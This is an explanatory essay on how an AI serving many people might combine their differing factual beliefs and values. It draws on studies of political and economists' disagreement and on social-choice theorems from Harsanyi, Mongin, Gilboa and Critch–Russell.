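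In one of these studies, 400 Americans judged how immoral six acts were. Liberals tend to condemn three of them, such as detaining illegal immigrants for long periods at the border. Conservatives tend to condemn the other three, such as burning the American flag. Participants also rated how vulnerable the immigrants, the flag and the other targets were. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, an earlier version of the paper by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, reports the effect sizes. Participants one standard deviation more conservative rated the acts that liberals condemn 0.47 standard deviations less immoral. Accounting for vulnerability ratings reduced this difference to 0.29. For the acts that conservatives condemn, it reduced the difference from 0.39 to 0.26.

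Perceived vulnerability therefore accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the political gap on these six acts, which is a lot for three short questions about each target but leaves most of the gap unexplained. Perceived vulnerability can outperform a rival theory without explaining most of the disagreement. In a larger study of 932 people, vulnerability ratings explained a further 2% to 10% of the variation in verdicts after the researchers controlled for ideology and moral foundations.

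"Vulnerable to harm" is probably not a purely factual notion either. The questionnaire asked whether each target was especially vulnerable to being harmed, to mistreatment and to victimization. Parts of this can be checked, for example by counting how often immigrants are assaulted or measuring how fast coral reefs are dying. But "mistreatment" means wrongful treatment, so a person who thinks the detention of illegal immigrants is justified will count less of it as mistreatment, even if she agrees with her opponents about every detail of the conditions. Womick and colleagues criticize Moral Foundations Theory for explaining moral judgments by other moral judgments, and a milder version of this criticism applies to their own questions.

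In a study of 396 people, the flag and the Bible scored 2.38 out of 5 for vulnerability, well above a frying pan and a block of concrete (1.36). Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible higher than liberals did. When asked how far each object was alive or had a mind, participants gave these two an average of only 1.40. Womick and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is not simply metaphorical, because people who saw the objects as more alive also saw them as more vulnerable. But perceived aliveness accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and the vulnerability ratings. A conservative may call the flag vulnerable to mistreatment because she thinks it deserves respect, which is a value judgment.

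Fetuses raise the same difficulty. Conservatives rated a four-week-old fetus as more vulnerable than liberals did, but both sides know that an abortion ends its development. They disagree about whether this harms someone, and further study of embryos could not settle that.

Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the paper's authors, draws a much stronger conclusion in University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026). She suggests that political conflict might ease if people discussed vulnerability directly, since their underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) reports results that give her some support. People at both political extremes rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, and differed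 mainly in how much more. But similar rankings of victims do not mean similar values when the rankings are partly moral judgments, and most of the political gap in verdicts remained after the researchers accounted for them.

Experiments offer a more direct test. In interviews during the 1990s, the developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb asked people to suppose that the facts were different, and they revised their moral verdicts. This shows that many moral verdicts depend on factual assumptions, but it is weaker evidence about where existing disagreements come from, because a verdict can depend on a fact that nobody disputes. Almost everyone would turn against a vaccine if they supposed it was poisonous, but two people who both know it is safe may still disagree about whether to make it compulsory.

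Womick and colleagues ran an experiment in which 506 people read about a wealthy executive refusing to give money to a homeless person. Dolan reports that participants who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less wrong, while those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more wrong. The writing task changed moral judgments, but perhaps by arousing sympathy rather than by changing what anyone believed about either person.

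### What economists disagree about

Economists are a good group for testing the opposite view, because their factual disagreements can be put in numbers. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that people who differ over economic policy usually differ in their predictions of what the policy would do. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this by surveying specialists at 40 leading American research universities. In 1996 they received replies from 65 labor economists (a 39% response rate) and 69 public economists (66%), who study taxes and government spending.

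Each economist rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favor). They also gave numerical estimates of relevant facts, such as how many teenage jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, and answered four questions about values, which covered redistribution, the trade-off between efficiency and equality, and whether individuals or society should bear responsibility. Fuchs and colleagues combined the four answers into one score from right to left. They then calculated how much of the variation in support for each proposal they could predict from values alone, from the relevant estimates alone, and from both together.

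| Proposal | Values alone | Estimates alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 3% | 51% |
| Raise welfare payments to families (labor economists) | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| End affirmative action | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favored retirement accounts | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Fund schools through the state | 11% | 24% | 27% |
| Require individual saving accounts | 2% | 9% | 10% |

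As far as the survey could measure, Friedman was wrong about these economists. Across all thirteen comparisons, values alone predicted an average of 26% of the variation and estimates alone predicted 10%. Adding the estimates to the values raised the share predicted by about 6 percentage points, while adding the values to the estimates raised it by about 22. On the minimum wage, economists' forecasts of teenage job losses had no detectable relationship to whether they supported an increase.

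The estimates did better than values on state funding of schools, where the only question was how it would change test scores. They also did better on a value added tax, but that result means little. The seven estimates accounted for 12% of the variation among 68 economists, and seven irrelevant numbers would be expected to account for about 10% by chance.

The survey may understate the role of facts because it included only a few factual questions for each proposal. For example, an economist may support a higher minimum wage because she thinks it will reduce poverty, but the survey had no question about that. Economists also interpreted some questions differently, which adds noise and weakens any correlation. Fuchs and colleagues checked this effect for one question, about how much men's working hours respond to pay. Differences between four definitions in use could account for less than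 a fifth of the variation in answers, so this kind of noise would not close the gap between 10% and 26%.

Answers to questions about values may also depend on beliefs about facts. Someone who thinks redistribution badly damages the economy will favor less of it, however much she cares about the poor. Fuchs and colleagues consider this objection and find it hard to rule out, but two of their questions come close to testing it. They asked economists how much redistribution they favored, then asked again supposing it could be done without any loss of efficiency. Support rose by about 12 points among labor economists and 16 among public economists, so their first answers did depend partly on how much efficiency they thought redistribution would lose.

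But the spread of the economists' answers barely changed when everyone supposed the cost was zero. The standard deviation went from 23 to 26 among labor economists and from 21 to 19 among public economists. If different beliefs about costs had been the main source of their conflict, their answers should have moved closer together. They may still have disagreed about other facts, such as what makes people poor, but efficiency was the factual dispute that economists would most naturally blame.

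### When people learn a fact

Economists know the research in their field, so their factual disagreements may be unusually small. Facts might change more minds among the general public, who have more to learn. In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), Stantcheva asked representative samples of Americans what they knew about income and estate taxes, what they thought the taxes did, and what they considered fair. She then broke down the gap between Democrats and Republicans into the parts associated with each factor. Views about fairness and government mattered most, and beliefs about economic damage mattered less.

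Stantcheva also showed some participants short instructional videos. One explained who gains and who loses from a tax, another explained its economic costs, and a third covered both and the trade-off between them. The video that covered only the costs did not change support for progressive taxes, but the other two increased it.

Stantcheva shows that one important class of factual beliefs, those about efficiency, does little to divide the parties on these taxes. It doesn't follow that tax policy is a conflict of values. Trust in government was among the factors that best explained the partisan gap, and whether the government wastes a large share of its revenue is a factual question. Stantcheva treats it as one in her own model of how people choose a tax rate. The video about winners and losers also conveyed facts and avoided recommendations. Its success may show that people lacked those facts,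 or the video may have reminded them of a concern for the poor that they already had.

Sometimes learning a single fact changes people's policy views considerably. Stantcheva describes an experiment, published in 2015, in which Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues told Americans that only about one household in 1,000 pays the estate tax. Most people had thought that far more households paid it, and support for the tax rose sharply. Information about the extent of inequality had only a moderate effect on support for redistribution, because it also lowered trust in government.

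Information can also change the views of only one side. *Motivated Political Reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2022) cites an experiment in which Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso gave people pessimistic information about the chances of moving up in society. People on the left became more pessimistic and wanted more redistribution, while people on the right did not.

Someone's policy view can rest on factual beliefs even when a correction fails to change it. If a report doubled Ben's estimate of safety from 0.2 to 0.4, he would still want a refusal, because his threshold is 0.5. In the data he would look like someone whose view doesn't depend on the facts, although his whole disagreement with Ana is factual. To detect such a disagreement, an experimenter would have to give people information strong enough to move their estimates past their thresholds.

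### When values shape beliefs

So far, beliefs and values have been separate inputs to a verdict. A rational person's beliefs can change what she wants, but what she wants should not change what she believes. Barron and colleagues give the example of eating meat. If she learns that animals suffer as people do, she may come to want a world of vegetarians, but wanting such a world is no evidence that animals suffer.

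People do not always keep to this order. In 2013 the psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto reported that the more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the fewer benefits and more drawbacks they expected it to have, in both artificial dilemmas and real controversies. They then gave people essays that argued for or against the inherent morality of capital punishment without mentioning its consequences. The essays still changed readers' beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks. It is convenient to believe that a policy one considers wrong is also ineffective, because this avoids a painful choice between principle and results.

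Barron and colleagues tested this in a preregistered online experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans in January 2020. The sample is 1,500 people in the abstract but 1,863 in the main text, spread over four groups. They chose six subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare, and wrote a factual statement and a moral statement about each. For example, the factual statement about animals was that they feel less pain than humans, and the moral statement was that it is wrong to eat them. One group judged how likely the factual statements were to be true. Another group answered the moral questions first, then judged the same factual statements.

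On average, the two groups reported almost identical beliefs, because opposite shifts on the left and right largely cancelled out. After answering the moral questions, people moved towards the typical beliefs of their own political side, even though they had received no new information. The shift was nearly as large as the original difference in beliefs between left and right.

The experiment made people's values more prominent but did not change them, so it is better evidence that thinking about a moral controversy alters what people report than that their values produced their beliefs in the first place. The moral questions may also have led people to see the factual ones as part of a party dispute and to answer as loyal partisans, without changing their private estimates. Some of the factual statements were ambiguous enough to make this easier. For example, whether "All countries benefit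 from the free movement of labor" is true depends partly on what one counts as a benefit. However, participants did not adjust their answers when doing so could have excused them from donating part of $3 to a charity or influenced another person's donation. That suggests they were trying to answer honestly, although the sums were small.

If values influence beliefs, then correlations between beliefs and verdicts exaggerate how much of the disagreement is about facts. A person who already condemns detention at the border may rate immigrants as more vulnerable because she condemns it, and her rating would then seem to explain the verdict that produced it. Fuchs and colleagues found some evidence of this even among specialists, whose values were correlated with their numerical estimates more often than chance would allow (the median correlation was 0.18 for labor economists and 0.15 for public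 economists). But beliefs could also influence values, since an economist who thinks equality is very expensive might come to value it less.

The order of questions matters when a developer surveys raters. A rater who has just said whether chatbots ought to give medical advice may report a different probability that the advice is safe. Asking for the probability first avoids this, but it may affect the rater's answer about what chatbots ought to do. Fuchs and colleagues randomly varied the order of questions for labor economists and found that those who gave their estimates first were less supportive of higher welfare payments. The order made no significant difference to their views on the other policies.

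### Does shared evidence end factual disputes?

Even a conflict that is entirely about facts may last a long time. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on an attempt to resolve one, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. The concerned participants were AI risk experts, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 25%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After they had exchanged arguments and evidence for about two months, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

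The sceptics and the concerned group still differed by more than a hundredfold, and they disagreed about whether an event will happen, not about how bad it would be. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of a twenty-point gap. The dispute was largely about how soon severe harm from AI might come, because the two groups agreed much more about the long run. When the institute asked about such harm over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

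Later events have not settled the disagreement either. In 2025 the institute scored the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the most accurate short-term forecasters did not hold systematically different views on long-term risk, so the scores gave neither side a good reason to defer to the other.

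These projects are not typical. The institute chose people for the collaboration because they disagreed, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. Economists have decades of data and read the same studies, but many are still very sure of different conclusions. When Fuchs and colleagues asked them for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true figure, 41% of labor economists' ranges on the typical question excluded their colleagues' average estimate.

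One question was an exception. Labor economists largely agreed on how much unions raise wages. Half of all the estimates lay between 10% and 15%, and only 12% of the ranges missed the average. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to H. Gregg Lewis, an economist who spent many years working out why studies of the subject had produced different results. His success suggests that it takes more than access to the same studies to bring people together. Somebody has to find out why the studies conflict. (Mathematicians have proved that ideal reasoners must agree under certain conditions, but few real disputes meet them.)

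People may also disagree about who can be trusted to do that work. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, argue that the most bitter moral conflicts often have a strong factual part, including disputes about which sources and experts are reliable. Further research can help resolve the facts, but this may be impossible for facts about the distant past or the future. A study will also not persuade someone who distrusts the people who carried it out. The paper develops these points from examples and does not measure how common the problem is. The forecasters show that a factual gap can survive even when both sides are willing to exchange evidence in good faith.

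### The factual share by type of issue

No study here supports a single percentage for all conflicts. The economists' survey comes closest, but values and estimates together predicted only about a third of the variation in their policy views. The other two-thirds may reflect facts that nobody asked about, values that four questions could not capture, different readings of the proposals, or noise. A developer who divided only the explained third between facts and values would ignore most of the disagreement.

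Facts matter most when people broadly share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. When the economists disagreed about school funding, their forecasts of test scores predicted about twice as much of the disagreement as their values did. People can also disagree about a policy because many of them are wrong about one decisive fact, as with the estate tax, and correcting that mistake can change opinion quickly.

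Values seem to account for most of the conflict that researchers can explain over how much to redistribute. The economists' answers barely converged when they assumed that redistribution had no economic cost, and beliefs about efficiency explain little of the American public's division over taxes. Stantcheva also cites a comparison of the United States and Scandinavia by Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, who found that the two populations differ in their views of fairness but not of efficiency.

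About a third of the political gap on moral controversies such as immigration and flag burning is associated with differences in perceived vulnerability. This is the best available figure for the role of factual beliefs, but it probably overstates how much perceived vulnerability contributes, because the vulnerability ratings contain moral judgments and may partly result from people's moral verdicts. It also leaves out other factual beliefs that could add to the total, such as whether immigration lowers wages. Disagreement about facts probably plays a substantial part in these conflicts, but probably not the largest one.

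The medical question is probably more like school funding than redistribution, because nearly everyone wants patients to be safe and someone can count how often the AI's answers are wrong. If the question is whether a chatbot should help a user argue for or against abortion, a larger share of the disagreement would probably remain after everyone accepted the same facts.

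## Should an AI follow a group that agrees for incompatible reasons?

Different beliefs can also make people agree. Two users may support the same policy because each expects it to produce the result he wants, even though they want opposite results. A developer who sees only their choices will see a consensus. The Pareto principle, one of Arrow's five conditions, requires her to act on it, because it holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The principle is hard to dispute when people agree on the facts, and in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used it to derive a rule for combining utilities.

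### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts. Suppose that each member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group's own ranking also maximises the expected value of some utility function *u₀*. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then

$$u_0(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)+c$$

Here *uᵢ* is the utility function of member *i*, *wᵢ* is her weight, and *c* is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. If the group also follows its members' unanimous preferences, no weight needs to be negative.

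To see why, take two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility. The group must be indifferent between them, so its evaluation can depend only on the list of members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, each member values the coin toss at the average of her values for the two, and so does the group. An evaluation that always averages in this way has to be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

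The theorem applies to Ana and Carla, who both think the medical answer is safe with probability 0.7. Answering is worth +4 to Ana and −2 to Carla. The group should answer if their weights are equal and refuse if Carla has more than two-thirds of the weight. The theorem does not determine the weights, but it does require the group to weigh one woman's utilities against the other's. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, note that Harsanyi took this as a strong argument for utilitarianism.

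In Harsanyi's setting, people can differ in what they want but not in the probabilities they assign, so Ben, who puts the chance of safety at 0.2, does not fit. To include him, economists use Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which each person has their own probabilities.

### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two men who agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure he will win. At exactly 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = +0.10 to each man, so both prefer to fight. If they both thought the chances were even, it would be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 to each.

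The Pareto principle requires society to rank the duel above peace. But the two men cannot both be right about their chances, and an observer can see this without knowing who is the better shot. If the first man wins with probability *q*, the duel is worth 6*q* − 5 to him and 1 − 6*q* to his opponent, which add up to −4 whatever *q* is. The first man gains only if *q* is above 5/6, and the second only if it is below 1/6, so they cannot both gain.

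The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity* in a paper he wrote in 1997 (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, 2015). The men agree because their disagreement about who will win cancels out their disagreement about who should win.

Voters can make the same mistake when they choose a voting rule. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, describe a group about to vote on an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. Everyone accepts a proposal to require a two-thirds majority for the amendment, because each side expects to win. At least one side must be wrong. If the group is evenly split, both are wrong, but only the supporters will regret the rule, because the amendment will fail.

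Contradictory beliefs can also lead a group to pass up a good compromise. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example with two people and three outcomes. The first person values outcome *a* at 1, *b* at 0 and the compromise *c* at 0.9. The second values *a* at 0, *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.8. A gamble will produce either *a* or *b*, and each person is 90% sure that it will produce their favourite. The gamble is therefore worth 0.9 to each, so the first is indifferent between it and the compromise, and the second prefers the gamble. But the gamble will give them a total of only 1, whichever outcome it produces, while the compromise would give them 1.7.

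Suppose people on both sides of the abortion debate want a chatbot to argue the question with users, because each side is confident that users will come round to its view. Every rater would then prefer an argumentative response to a neutral one. An ideal reward model would score the argumentative response higher, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. A developer who asked for probabilities only where raters disagreed about which response was better would not discover that these raters' beliefs conflict, because they all prefer the same response.

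### Why one probability cannot serve everyone

A group might try to avoid such mistakes by forming its beliefs from its members' beliefs and its values from their values, and then maximising expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied such procedures, requiring the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets these conditions, meaning that the group always takes its probabilities from one member.

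Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. He took a single group with given beliefs and utilities, and assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms. He also assumed, roughly, that no member's beliefs or utilities are a mixture of the others'. If the group must share every unanimous strict preference, it has to copy one member's beliefs or one member's utilities. If it must also prefer any option that some members prefer and nobody opposes, no rule works. The result does not apply when everyone has the same beliefs, which is Harsanyi's case, or when everyone has the same utilities.

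A simple example shows where the conflict comes from. Under one version of the Pareto principle, a group must rank one option at least as high as another if every member does. Suppose Ana wants a concert ticket and Ben does not care whether she gets one. She can either get a ticket if the AI's medical answer proves safe, or enter a draw that everyone agrees gives her a 60% chance of one. Ana thinks the answer has a 70% chance of being safe, so she prefers the first offer, and Ben is indifferent. The group must therefore rank the first offer at least as high as the draw. If it places any value on Ana getting a ticket, it must put the chance of safety at 60% or more.

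Suppose Ben would like a ticket and Ana does not care whether he gets one. Ben thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the answer is safe, so he prefers a draw with an agreed 30% chance of winning the ticket to getting it only if the answer is safe. By the same reasoning as before, the group must put the chance of safety at 0.3 or less. It cannot meet both requirements, so it has to give one person's ticket no value. If it ignores Ben, further offers to Ana at different odds force its probability to exactly 0.7, and it adopts her beliefs as well as her values.

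In effect, the Pareto principle requires the group to use Ana's probability for whatever matters to Ana and Ben's for whatever matters to Ben. Expected utility theory allows the group only one probability. (An AI could instead let its principals' different beliefs work like bets, so that events decide whose wishes count for more. The next section discusses this.)

A developer who asks raters separately about facts and values, then combines the answers, must therefore accept that the result will sometimes overrule a unanimous group. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa considered a case, which Gilboa and colleagues compare to the duel, where every expert on a panel prefers one option but the experts' average probabilities and average utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were right.

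### Applying unanimity only where people agree on the odds

Like Raiffa, most theorists resolve the conflict by keeping expected utility for the group and giving up the unrestricted Pareto principle. Mongin points out that this choice needs an argument, because even if a rational person must maximise expected utility, it does not follow that a group must.

His own objection to the principle does not depend on that assumption. He argues that a decision-maker needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that these reasons are the beliefs and values behind people's preferences, not the preferences themselves. When people's reasons contradict each other, a decision-maker who may consult only those reasons has no basis for a decision. The agreement then does not justify the option, which may still be a good one.

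Gilboa and colleagues replace the principle with a weaker one, the *restricted Pareto principle*. It applies only to options for which all members agree on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group which maximises expected utility satisfies this condition exactly when

$$p_0(E)=\sum_i v_i\,p_i(E)\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_0(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)+c$$

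for every event *E* and outcome *x*, where the belief weights *vᵢ* add up to 1. Further conditions of the kind that Harsanyi and Mongin used ensure that the weights are positive, so that both sums are true weighted averages, up to scale. Without them, the theorem still permits a dictator.

Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also settles what the group believes when its members disagree. The proof starts with an event that every member considers exactly 50% likely. One option gives *x* if the event happens and *y* if it does not, and another gives the reverse. Every member is indifferent between the two options, so the group must be too. Unless the group values *x* and *y* equally, it must also consider the event 50% likely. The proof assumes that events can be divided arbitrarily finely, which provides enough agreed events to extend this constraint to disputed ones.

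In the duel, equal weights give each man a 0.5 probability of winning and an expected utility of −2, so the group prefers peace. If each man had the same weight in the average of beliefs as in the average of utilities, the group would endorse the duel only if one of them had more than about 98.8% of the weight. The theorem also allows a person's two weights to differ, so a pharmacologist could count for more when the group estimates safety than when it weighs harm.

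The theorem leaves the choice of weights open, but Brandl derives them from further axioms, including one that treats all members alike. The group then averages its members' probabilities, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds the utilities up. Rescaling gives the utilities a common unit, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally for everyone, so someone for whom an unsafe answer could be fatal would count no more than someone who is mildly curious.

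Even when people agree on a probability, the group may be wrong to adopt it. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, since the total is even only if the other person also drew one. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%. If both say 10%, every weighted average of their answers is 10%, but the observer can be certain that the total is even, because both must have drawn white balls.

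The restricted principle requires the group to adopt that 10%. Pivato and Tchouante call this flaw "complementary ignorance", meaning that people agree only because each lacks what the other knows. If the two people heard each other's answers, each could work out what the other had drawn, and both would become certain that the total was even. Raters usually work alone, so a developer who averages their estimates may discard evidence that a short exchange between the raters would reveal.

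Pivato and Tchouante conclude that one theorem should not settle both a group's beliefs and its values, because combining beliefs is a problem about knowledge and combining values is a problem of ethics. They derive Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities from a condition that does not determine the group's beliefs. The condition uses events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as whether a distant decimal place of some measured quantity is a 7. Almost everyone will put the chance near one in ten, however much they disagree about the quantity itself. A separate theorem deals with beliefs. A developer can therefore accept the argument for adding up utilities without having to average probabilities, and can choose another pooling method, such as a geometric average, on its merits.

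### When people are unsure of the probabilities

The theorems so far assume that each person has an exact probability for everything, but many people would say only that the medical answer is probably safe. Allowing vaguer beliefs removes the impossibility to some extent. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group can satisfy the full Pareto principle and still give everyone weight if its members' ranges of plausible probabilities overlap. If Ana accepts anything from 0.5 to 0.8 and Ben anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the group's range must lie between 0.5 and 0.6.

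Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this solution is fragile. In his model, people take some probabilities more seriously than others. Each person has a function *cᵢ(p)*, which is zero for the probabilities she finds most plausible and larger for those she finds less so. Under the Pareto principle, the group's own function *c₀* must satisfy

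$$c_0(p)\ \ge\ w_i\,c_i(p)$$

for every member and every *p*. The group must find some probability most plausible, so *c₀* has to be zero somewhere. At that point *cᵢ* must also be zero for every member with a positive weight. The group can therefore give everyone weight only if they all share a most plausible probability. If Ana's is 0.70 and Ben's is 0.69, the group has to ignore one of them, even if both take the whole range from 0.5 to 0.8 seriously.

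The proof assumes that each person cares about some outcomes that nobody else cares about, like the concert tickets. This is a mild assumption for a large group of users. The result strengthens the case for restricting the principle, because a principle that disenfranchises Ben over a difference of one percentage point is too demanding for a group.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that spurious unanimity can arise even when people accept exactly the same range of probabilities. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state of the world, and −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob in the other. The status quo is worth 0 to both. They agree that the first state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Each will call one policy at least as good as another only if that holds at every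 probability in this range.

| Probability of the first state | Reform for Ann | Reform for Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | +10 | −40 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −40 |
| 0.8 | +10 | −50 | −40 |

Ann does not judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform would be better for her at a probability of 0.8. Neither does Bob, because the reform would be better for him at 0.2. But a group that weighs them equally must prefer the status quo, because the total is −40 at every probability. This violates the seemingly natural requirement that a group should not judge one option at least as good as another if no member does. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if tastes are varied enough, this requirement forces the group to ignore somebody's values unless all its members share a single exact probability.

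Their remedy is to apply the requirement only where people want the same outcomes. Then, whichever plausible probability we pick from each member, the group must treat some weighted average of those probabilities as plausible. This usefully prevents the group from seeming more certain than its members by dropping the possibilities that made them hesitate.

Hesitation about values causes less trouble. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, a companion paper by Kurata and Nakamura (2026), covers people who accept the same exact probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes, so each has several possible utility functions. The same requirement no longer forces the group to ignore anyone. However we pick one possible utility function from each member, the group's own set must include some weighted sum of those picked. If a rating scheme lets people answer "unsure", the developer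 will not know which of the two results applies without asking what they are unsure about.

### The case for following the group anyway

One argument for respecting unanimity appeals to democracy. If laws get their authority from the people, then anything the people decide unanimously should be done, regardless of their reasons. Mongin replies that deciding on something is different from preferring it. A candidate can win every vote even though some voters preferred someone else and voted strategically. The result is legitimate, but the Pareto principle does not apply, because the voters' preferences were not unanimous. He accepts that agreement for conflicting reasons is a problem for democracy too, but doubts that it is serious enough to undermine the authority of a vote.

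Two principals who jointly instruct an AI assistant have made a decision, and the assistant has some reason to respect it even if they expect different results. Raters who choose the same response in separate sessions have not made a joint decision. The developer uses their choices as evidence of what would serve them, and that evidence is weaker when the raters hold contradictory beliefs.

Another argument is that people trade because they want different things, and nobody asks a buyer and a seller to agree on their reasons. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, reply that trade based on different tastes is acceptable because tastes cannot be wrong, but that when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. They propose that a unanimous preference should count only if a single set of beliefs could justify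 it for everyone.

This no-betting test is less strict than the restricted Pareto principle. If two raters have Ana's values, and one puts the chance of safety at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, they both want the full answer. The restricted principle does not apply because they disagree about the odds, but their agreement passes the no-betting test because a shared estimate of 0.8 would justify the answer for both. The duel fails the test because no shared estimate would lead both men to fight.

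Mongin would go further and disregard some agreements between people who share all their beliefs. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Everyone knows it will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and regret the second, while the "sentimentalists" feel the opposite, and each group thinks the good outweighs the bad. Mongin holds their agreement should carry no weight, because their reasons conflict. This is much less convincing than his argument about contradictory beliefs, because both groups will get what they expect and prefer it to having no bridge. By Harsanyi's theorem, any positive weights on their utilities favour building it.

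To apply any of these tests, an AI has to know what people believe, which it often cannot infer from their choices. The duellists might think it dishonourable to back down. If fighting is worth an extra 3 to each man whether he wins or loses, the duel at even odds is worth −2 + 3 = +1 to both, and their agreement is genuine. An observer who saw only that both men chose to fight could not tell this case from the original one.

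Asking people what they would do at different odds can separate the two cases. If each man would back down on learning that his chance was 50%, their agreement depends on overconfidence, whereas the men who care about honour would still fight. An assistant with two principals could ask them this before acting and tell them that their expectations contradict each other. They might then change their minds, as the people with the urn would, or keep their estimates, as the forecasters who argued about AI risk for two months mostly did. A developer working from ratings has no joint decision to respect, so she has more reason to settle the factual question as well as she can and then work out what the raters' values favour given the answer.

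## Should an AI serve each person according to that person's own beliefs?

The impossibility results in the previous section assume that a group, or an AI acting for it, has one probability for each event. An AI could instead use Ana's probabilities to estimate how well an action would serve Ana and Ben's to estimate how well it would serve Ben, without deciding who is right. Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that people with different beliefs should want a shared AI to work this way if they don't want to miss any change that would help one of them without hurting the others. He also proved that such an AI has to shift its priorities over time towards the people whose predictions come true.

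### A bet on the colour of a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the result with two *principals*, the people or bodies on whose behalf an AI acts. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon receive a cake and decide who gets it. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Before anyone sees the cake, Alice and Bob have to choose the robot's policy, which specifies what it will do after each possible observation.

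If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob expects the same, so both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem recommends, could not offer them this bet, and no choice of weights would give both of them an expected 27. Let Alice's weight be *r* and Bob's 1 − *r*. Giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore splits the cake when *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives Alice all of it when *r* is above 2/3 and Bob all of it when *r* is below 1/3. At exactly 2/3, splitting ties with giving Alice the whole cake, and the robot could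 use the colour to choose between them, but Bob would never get more than half.

### How the weights change

Critch and Russell look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that nobody can improve for one principal without making them worse for another, when each principal judges by their own beliefs. The robot can choose between two policies at random, and each principal values the mixture at the average of the two. The pairs of expected utilities that it can achieve therefore form a region without dents, and every point on the outer edge of such a region maximises some weighted sum

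$$w_A\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A]+w_B\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_A$ is an expectation that uses Alice's probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}_B$ one that uses Bob's.

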